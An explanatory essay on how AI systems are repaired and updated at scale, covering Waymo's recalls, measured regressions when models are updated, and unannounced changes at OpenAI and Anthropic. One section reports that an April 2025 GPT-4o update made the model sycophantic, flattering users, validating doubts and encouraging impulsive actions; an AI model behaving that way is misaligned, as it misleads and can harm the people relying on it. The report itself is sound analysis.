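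Austin's human drivers may have improved as a group, though that evidence is uncertain too. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that the district saw 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before BusPatrol put cameras on all 519 of the district's buses in 2024. It now sees a little over 7,000, which would be a fall of 30% to 42%. He attributed the fall to fewer repeat offenders. If he is right, repeat offences must have been common before, because they seem to be only a small share of violations now. But Pickford said in January that the district had issued more than 7,000 tickets. If he meant since August, the school year might end with no fewer violations than before the cameras.

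Even if the fall is real, thousands of people still pass Austin's buses illegally each year, and most have never had a ticket for it. Waymo corrected a fault in all its cars within two months of the first known event, and its violations in Austin then seem to have fallen faster than those of human drivers. But because Waymo could change every car at once, its critics could fairly expect more than a partial improvement.

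### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls are a second test of whether a fleet-wide repair lasts. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described two groups of failures. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone.

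The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the causes. It said the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so this fault, unlike the school-bus one, did not come from a single recent release.

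Waymo started installing the update on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that entered one.

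Cars were driving into closed lanes again by the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones. A day after that, according to Rivers, another Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

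California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson said the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on the remedy.

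It is unclear whether the failures had the same cause. They look alike, especially those of 18 May and 9 November, when cars drove past cones into closed lanes, but the accounts of the November recall describe what the cars did and do not identify a cause in the software. The June update may have fixed how the cars handled some kinds of closure but not others, as KataGo's training fixed its play in some ring positions but left it vulnerable to variants. A later release may have undone part of the repair, or a separate fault may have produced the same behaviour.

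The November recall included Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. If sixth-generation cars also drove into closed lanes, either the two generations share the fault or the newer system has one of its own. Even a company that owns its whole fleet can therefore fail to get a fix to every car, because a repair to one generation's software does not automatically carry over to the next.

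### What operating limits can do at once

Waymo responded to several of these problems by restricting where or when its cars drove, most quickly after a flood. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. Its software detected the water but slowed the car instead of stopping it. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 of its driverless cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

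| Problem | Limit on operation | Software remedy for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | None; Waymo refused Austin's request | 5 to 17 November 2025, six to eight weeks after the first known event |
| Flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026, the day of the event | Still in development on 6 May |
| Freeway construction zones | 19 May 2026, the day after seven cars entered one | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
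| Closed freeway lanes | Nationwide on 18 November 2026, nine days after three cars entered them | Still in development in late November |

Waymo could impose these limits before it understood the faults, like the hospital that stops using a scan-reading program on children. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so the limit also protects against undiscovered causes and mistakes by remote workers. The limit is also easier to check, because Waymo can see from a car's location whether it is on a freeway, but can only estimate from tests how the car will react to an unfamiliar arrangement of cones.

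Austin's school district asked Waymo for such a limit to protect children around school buses. It would have kept the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, a little over eight hours a day. Four days later, NHTSA sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused to pause, and the district recorded six more violations by early March. The one on 12 January fell within the requested hours, and most of the others probably did too, since buses carry students at those times.

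Waymo's refusal is defensible if its cars are safer than the drivers who would have replaced them, because some passengers would have gone by ordinary car instead. Keeping the cars off only the streets with bus stops at those hours might have had much smaller drawbacks, but the cars would have needed accurate routes and timetables for 519 buses.

Limits also last only as long as the operator keeps them. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo planned to restrict freeway driving until it had changed its operations, and within a month its cars were in closed lanes near San Francisco. It let the cars back onto freeways after the June update, but had to take them off again by November. Each limit prevented failures while in force, but how long the improvement lasted afterwards depended on the repair.

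A limit does not work for some faults, because nobody can tell in advance where they will matter. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another about intersections where police direct traffic. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and then collided with something after its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. Police can start directing traffic at almost any intersection after a crash or a power cut, so Waymo could not have avoided all such intersections without closing its service. It updated the software instead, finishing on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

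## Updates that break what used to work

Waymo's school-bus fault came from a routine software release. Updates to trained models often cause regressions like this. When a developer sends every copy the same patch, every copy also gets any new fault in it.

### Counting what an update breaks

To measure regression, engineers run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right:

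negative flip rate = cases newly wrong / cases the old version got right.

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 10,000 cases from 90% to 93%, with a negative flip rate of 4%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,640 | 360 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

The update fixes 660 cases and breaks 360, for a net gain of 300. Someone who compares only the two accuracy figures won't see the 360 new errors, which make up more than half of the new version's 700 errors. A business that relies on the model for 50 tasks, all of which the old version did correctly, should expect about two to break. If each task breaks independently, the chance that none breaks is only 13%.

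Many researchers divide by all cases instead of only the ones the old version got right, which would make the rate 3.6% in this example. The two measures differ more when the old version was often wrong.

### Why correcting one case disturbs others

In a conventional program, an engineer can often change the rule for leap years without touching the currency conversion code. A trained model uses the same weights for unrelated tasks, so training that corrects some cases also changes the model's scores for other inputs. Most of these changes are too small to affect an answer, but if a model scores a photograph 5.1 for "cat" and 5.0 for "dog", a correction elsewhere that raises the "dog" score by 0.2 will change the answer to "dog".

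Ordinary training does nothing to stop an update from breaking what used to work. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that training reduces the average probability of error without constraining what the model does in any particular case. An updated model can also lose robustness, so an attacker can fool it with an altered input that the old version would have handled correctly.

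Close calls like the cat photograph account for only some of the flips. According to *ELODI* (2022), flips typically include mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence, so a developer who checks only the uncertain answers will miss some of these mistakes.

Flips also occur when a developer trains a replacement from scratch. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training photographs but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet on 10.4% of the test images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the test images and fix errors on about as many. Training can produce many sets of weights with similar average error but different mistakes. Because such models err on different cases, they are useful for checking each other,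 but swapping one for the other is disruptive.

### Flips in language models

A year after Yan and colleagues' work on images, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. They replaced versions of BERT, Google's 2018 model, with larger or newer models on tasks such as recognising when two questions mean the same thing. Every update they measured introduced new errors in at least 1.98% of all cases, while the average gain in accuracy was 1.4 percentage points. Training the same model again with a different random seed also introduced new errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to three in ten of an updated model's errors were ones the old model had not made.

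Those models were small by today's standards, but newer ones regress too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested six updates to openly available models from 2023 to 2025, most with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, two of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, for example, changed the model's answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" from the blue whale to the howler monkey. On one programming set, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and after each of the five main updates the new version failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8%.

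Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether they could predict which answers an update would break, which would let a company send the risky ones to a person. They tried measures of how confident a model was and measures of how differently the two versions treated the same text. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Combining measures rarely helped.

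Even the better measures worked well only when the researchers knew which questions the old version had answered correctly, and a company seldom has that information. On one multiple-choice set, they took pairs of questions that the old version had answered correctly, one of which the update had broken. The new model was less confident about the broken one in 82% to 85% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. When they included questions that the old version had got wrong, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new model also had low confidence on many questions that neither version could answer. The old model's low confidence predicted which answers the update would break fairly well on multiple-choice questions but little better than chance on programming, so the broken cases were not simply the hardest ones.

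#### Grading search results

Commercial models can lose far more when a customer changes the model but keeps the same instructions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With one prompt, the model gave a grade directly. With the other, it rated how well the passage answered a list of questions about the query, and those ratings were then converted into a grade.

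When the researchers replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of grades went from correct to incorrect under the direct prompt, and 11.5% did under the question list. The paper describes these as shares of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right, but they must be shares of all grades. Accuracy under the direct prompt fell by about 21 percentage points, from 58% to 37%, and getting 28% of the earlier correct grades wrong could have lowered it by at most 16 points. The new model therefore got nearly half of the earlier correct grades wrong under the direct prompt and about a quarter under the question list. Accuracy under the question list still rose slightly, because the new model corrected more grades than it got newly wrong.

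A model that gives a 3 where a person gave a 2 counts as wrong, so many of the losses may be small differences in grade. A customer might also recover some of the losses by rewriting the prompt for the new model. Waiting for the next release would not have helped, since GPT-5.4 Mini did about as badly under the direct prompt. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain so large a fall, but it may account for some of the smaller losses. When the researchers repeated the test three times with Google's Gemini models, total accuracy hardly changed, but individual grades could still have varied.

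They also looked for causes in the reasoning that the Gemini models wrote before each grade. They used one of those models to classify the failures and checked 50 by hand. Under the direct prompt, the newer version fixated on a single word or detail in 31.3% of the failures. Under the question list, it was too strict with marginally relevant passages in 33.3%, and in 18.3% it reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Some flips therefore seem to be systematic errors. A developer who notices that a new version is too strict might correct many of them with one change, though that change would also need testing for regressions.

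#### Replacing one part of a product

A product built on a language model can regress even if the model stays the same. Many such products search a collection of documents and give the model what they find. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a traditional keyword search with three newer methods on three sets of questions. The newer methods found relevant passages for more questions in every comparison. But when only the top result counted, they failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions that keyword search had handled. When the top ten results counted, they failed on 1.9% to 12.4%.

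The table puts several of these updates on the same two scales.

| Update | Accuracy before and after | Correct answers lost, as a share of all cases | Correct answers lost, as a share of earlier correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained again from a new random start (Yan and colleagues) | 69.8% to 69.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| BERT to a larger BERT, matching questions (Xie and colleagues) | 90.8% to 91.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
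| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, direct prompt (Yu and colleagues) | about 58% to 37% | 28.0% | about 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, question list (Yu and colleagues) | about 45% to 48% | 11.5% | about 25% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, direct prompt (Yu and colleagues) | about 48% to 49% | 2.3% | about 5% |
| Keyword search to a newer method, ten results (Irankhah and Arif) | 46.3% to 85.7% | 1.8% | 3.9% |

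The table suggests that an update's gain in accuracy is a poor guide to its losses, though the tasks differ too much to rank the updates. The new search method found passages for 1,422 questions that keyword search had failed on and lost only 63, so most users would welcome it. The larger BERT's losses were eight times its net gain.

### Who benefits when one system improves

Even an update that breaks little may not help the people who most need a repair. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an audit of nine commercial systems for analysing images, speech and text, from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The researchers had 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022, so they could check whether improving one system reduced the number of cases that every competitor also failed on.

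*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) concludes that most model improvements do not significantly reduce the failures that all systems share. The gains went largely to cases that other systems already handled correctly.

A voice assistant might misunderstand 100 of its 1,000 users, 40 of whom every rival product also misunderstands. If an update fixed the problem for a random 30 of the 100, about 12 of them would be people whom no product had understood before. The audit's results suggest that the number would be smaller, and that most of the 30 could already have switched to a rival. Some shared failures may be impossible to fix, for instance because a recording is unclear or its label is wrong. The audited systems are also older than today's models. Still, a developer can report higher accuracy without having helped anyone whom every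 system fails.

### What a flip costs people who rely on the old version

People who use a system long enough learn where they can trust it. A translator may know that a program handles contracts well but gets idioms wrong, and so check only the idioms. If an update fixes the idioms but introduces mistakes in contracts, the translator will check the wrong passages. A new error can therefore do more damage than an old one that users knew to look for.

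Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game. Paid online workers had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's advice earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Someone who always accepted the advice would break even on average, so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

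Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update introduced no new kinds of error, so Marvin might now err only on small blue squares, for example. In another group, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects that workers had learned to trust it with. The first group's results improved. The second group did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin until they learned the new pattern.

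Under these payments, a more accurate adviser could leave its users worse off. Before the update, a worker who has learned Marvin's error pattern accepts 80 correct answers out of every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose Marvin now makes only 15 errors per 100, all on objects that the worker used to trust. A worker who keeps the old habits still accepts 80 answers, but 65 are right and 15 are wrong, so the worker earns only 20 cents.

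In this artificial game, workers saw the result of every decision immediately, so they could adjust quickly. A doctor may wait weeks to learn that a prediction was wrong, and might take much longer to notice that an update had changed which predictions to trust. But a doctor knows medicine and might recognise a bad prediction, whereas the researchers designed the game so that nobody could become an expert in it. An incompatible update also disrupts people less if they have only just started using a system, because they have no old habits to unlearn.

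A developer can change every copy at the same time, but each user has to relearn the system separately, which weakens the case for repairing once. In the example of 10,000 cases, the update fixed 660 and broke 360. If a new error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an old one, that update does more harm than good until people adjust, even though accuracy rose by three percentage points.

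### Ways to reduce regressions

The most common protection is a regression test, a fixed set of cases that each new version has to pass before release. Developers usually include past failures and the tasks that matter most to customers. Running the tests takes little effort, but people have to choose the cases and work out the right answers. To save labour, engineers can run the old and new versions on a large set of unlabelled cases and review only those where the answers differ. In the example, that would mean checking somewhat more than 1,000 cases instead of 10,000.

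Tests can still miss rare regressions. If an update breaks one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. A developer also can't reject every update that introduces an error, because that would block nearly all updates, including those that repair dangerous faults. But it can set stricter limits where errors do more harm. A medical chatbot's developer might reject any update that causes new mistakes about drug doses but tolerate a few about clinic opening hours.

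#### Training the new model to agree with the old one

Developers can also discourage flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on cases that the old model got right. In outline, training then minimises

error + λ · (difference from the old model, weighted towards its correct answers),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. When they retrained an image classifier with the same design, this reduced the flips from 6.44% of all images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%.

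That case was easy because the new model had no more to learn than the old one. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) tried the same method with an old classifier that knew 500 kinds of object and a new one that had to learn 1,000. Flips among the original 500 fell only from 9.15% to 7.55%, and the overall error rate rose from 32.9% to 34.7%. Keeping a new model close to the old one can make it harder for the new model to learn what the update is meant to add.

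Ricci and colleagues' own method widens the margin for old categories, which is the gap between the score for the right answer and the highest score for any wrong one. Margins tend to shrink when a classifier has to learn more categories. A cat photograph that the old model classified easily may become a close call once the new model also has to recognise dogs. During training, the researchers added a bonus to the new categories' scores, so the model had to learn a wider margin for the old categories to make up for it. The model kept some of that extra margin when they removed the bonus. They also trained the model to imitate both the old version and a separate new one on cases those models got right.

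This reduced flips to about 6%, but it required training an extra model and finding the right size for the bonus. One variant kept overall error about the same, while the other raised it to 34.1%. Both variants left about two-thirds of the flips. These results come from image classifiers far smaller than commercial language models, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a chatbot.

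Averaging the answers of several models also makes updates more stable, because the models' individual quirks partly cancel out. Yan and colleagues reduced flips to 1.70% by replacing both the old and new classifiers with groups of models, which were also more accurate. But each group had about 16 times as many weights as a single classifier, and the researchers thought using them at large scale would take too much computation. ELODI trains a single model to imitate such a group, so most of the extra computation happens during training instead of use.

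#### Keeping the old version available

A developer can also keep the old version running and send it some of the requests. This only helps if the developer can tell which requests the new version is likely to break, and Sheng and Lu found no reliable way to do so. In three trial cases, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems in a set of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes cancelled most or all of the benefit.

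Going back to the old version for everything is simpler, but it undoes whatever the update improved. On the search-grading task, Yu and colleagues found that moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned a correct grade into a wrong one in 6.7% of cases, while moving back would do so in 21.8%. If the update patched a dangerous fault, going back would also restore that fault to every copy.

Combining the two versions' answers can work better when the task allows it. Irankhah and Arif merged the keyword results with those of a newer search method and still returned only ten passages. On one set of questions, this reduced the number of newly broken questions from 97 to 23, but also cut the net gain from 1,177 to 873. On another set, simply alternating between the two lists reduced losses and increased the net gain. However, the developer has to run and maintain both versions.

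A staged rollout, like the one Waymo used for its school-bus patch, works best for catching failures that are immediately obvious, such as crashes. If an update makes a model slightly worse at summarising contracts, the first customers may not notice before everyone else receives it.

A system that delivers fixes to every computer can also deliver a fault to all of them, as happened in July 2024 with an update to ordinary software. The security company CrowdStrike sent new rules for detecting attacks to its program on customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one rule had to check a 21st piece of data, but the program supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. The mismatch dated from February, but earlier rules and tests had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program had never read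 it. The company's checking tool also assumed 21 values and approved the file. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update disabled millions of devices worldwide. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number were back online. CrowdStrike had sent the rules to all these computers rather than in stages. It now releases such rules to successively larger groups and lets customers choose when to receive them.

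## Updates that users are not told about

CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong when its faulty file crashed their computers. People who use a language model may not notice when its developer changes it, or may suspect a change but have no way to check. The advantage claimed for AI is that a developer can quickly correct every copy, but each correction also makes the system different from the one its users tested.

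Suppose a hospital has a model summarise 500 discharge letters, finds five serious errors, and decides this is good enough. A month later, the developer retrains the model to fix a fault that a law firm reported. The hospital may now have a better system, but it no longer knows the error rate on discharge letters. It can repeat the test if it hears about the change, but otherwise it will keep relying on a result that may no longer hold.

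### What a model's name guarantees

Developers often give a model two kinds of name. An alias, such as "gpt-4o", points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. A dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", should always point to the same version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of weaknesses in software built on language models, treats the use of an alias as a defect, because the program's behaviour can then change without anyone editing its code.

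Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked what nine model developers disclose about their model versions. Some model names are aliases, which a developer can point to a different model over time. The alias "deepseek-chat", for instance, pointed to a succession of models over ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine developers had versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could use to stay on a fixed version, and only two published a list of the versions their aliases pointed to. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety report. One researcher scored the developers from public documents, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

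Even a dated name covers only part of what determines an answer.

| Layer | Example of a change | What a dated name guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training to make answers friendlier | The same weights, on the developer's word |
| Serving software and hardware | A new way of sharing requests among servers | Nothing |
| Default settings | Less reasoning before each answer | Nothing, unless customers choose the setting themselves |
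| Instructions | A sentence that asks for shorter answers | Nothing in a finished product such as a chatbot |
| Surrounding tools | A new filter, or a new rule for what to keep from earlier in a conversation | Nothing |

Companies that build their own products usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly. They can write their own instructions and choose many of the settings, so they control more of these layers than a chatbot user does. But the same model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not.

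### A GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, though not all will have used this version.

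The automated tests before release had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

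OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was a poor test for this fault because it also depended partly on whether people liked the answers.

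By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the old version and did not need to understand the fault before removing it.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future, to test for sycophancy, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

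### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped in the software that serves Anthropic's Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic had said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number (Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*). The faults in the serving software could make answers worse without any change to the weights.

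Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains three faults. One began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

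On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused another fault. It sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that should rarely appear, so Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made basic errors in code.

New code released around the same time exposed the remaining fault, which was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next token is and choosing among the most likely ones. Anthropic's software used a shortcut to find those tokens, and the compiler fault sometimes made the shortcut leave out the most likely one. A workaround that engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024 had also been hiding this fault. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

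Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the load balancing. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

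The company released a fix for the routing on 4 September and finished rolling it out by 18 September. On 2 September it reversed the setting that had corrupted answers. Between 4 and 12 September it removed from different models the code that had exposed the compiler fault. It also promised more sensitive tests, which would run continuously on the servers that answer users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who thought the company also needed more conventional software tests of individual components.

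### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, this time with the software around its models. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes, none of which affected customers who used the models through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Users soon said the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

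On 26 March, Anthropic released a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The tool was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.

On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail, and the text between actions to 25 words. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

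Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but it struggled at first to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion fault. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test.

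The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in its next release.

Anthropic described the idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he prompted more in them than in new ones. A developer's idea of ordinary use can therefore be wrong for some of its heaviest users. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, another user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her findings fitted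 the causes Anthropic identified, though its explanation did not confirm all her claims.

Anthropic announced the change to reasoning effort in a message inside the product, but its account mentions no notice to users about the other two changes. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

The company now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It will run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. The company will wait before releasing any change that might reduce quality, and will then release it gradually.

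### How long the repairs took

| Change or fault | Layer | Time in use | Announced when made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Weights | About 5 days | No |
| Misrouted requests | Serving software | 30 days to the first fix | No, an unintended fault |
| Corrupted answers | Serving software | Up to 8 days | No, an unintended fault |
| Most likely token dropped | Serving software | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | No, an unintended fault |
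| Lower reasoning effort | Default setting | 34 days | Yes |
| Deleted reasoning | Surrounding tools | 15 days | No notice mentioned |
| Limit on length | Instructions | 4 days | No notice mentioned |

OpenAI and Anthropic repaired or reversed all seven centrally, without retraining millions of users. This supports the claim that AI errors are easier to fix. InfoQ cites one user who still found instructions calling for brevity after Anthropic withdrew the length limit, but that is weak evidence that the repair failed.

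The companies took longer to notice and diagnose the problem than to repair it. A dated public list of changes might have helped, because users could have compared it with the day their results got worse. But Anthropic knew when it had made its changes and still needed time to connect them with the complaints.

The announced change lasted longest. Anthropic had made it deliberately and at first considered it a reasonable tradeoff between speed and quality, so engineers had no bug to find. The announcement at least let users who disagreed choose the old setting.

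### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Researchers were arguing about unexplained changes well before these cases. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) still cite this result as evidence of harmful drift.

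Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the test program from running it. The researchers who ran the test had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. In another test, the models had to judge whether numbers were prime, and all the numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no, so accuracy collapsed even though neither version was working out the answer.

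Formatting marks would still have broken a customer's software if it expected plain code, even if the model could program as well as before. But that failure is easier to repair, because the customer can remove the marks with a few lines of code but cannot restore an ability that the model has lost.

OpenAI had also labelled the March and June models as separate versions, so the study did not show that a pinned model had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes more recent work in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

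### How an outsider can detect a change

The simplest way to check for an unannounced update is to ask the model a fixed set of test questions at intervals. Answers vary from one run to the next, so the customer has to work out whether a lower score is due to chance. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing two runs only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If the model is no worse, about half of these answers should have changed from right to wrong (negative flips) and half from wrong to right.

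Suppose a company asks a model the same 1,000 questions twice, and accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. If the company treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, it would calculate about a 7% probability of a fall at least this large by chance. But suppose 65 answers went from right to wrong and 35 went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 65 or more of the 100 would be for the worse only about 0.2% of the time, so the company has much stronger evidence that the model got worse.

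The same reasoning shows how many questions a test needs. If the company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, its chance of detecting a real decline is about

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ · √(N / p)),

where δ is the fall in accuracy, N is the number of questions, p is the share of questions on which the runs differ, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is 10%, the company needs about 690 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall, and about 6,200 for a one-point fall. Kübler and colleagues found that their tests could identify falls as small as 0.3% as real declines.

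A fixed test detects only the kinds of error it covers. OpenAI could have tested the model on thousands of questions about mathematics and medicine and still missed the flattery. Chishti and colleagues therefore suggest that each customer write down what its own product requires, test each risk separately, and reject an update that fails any of the tests. An update that broke billing code would then be rejected even if it improved general knowledge.

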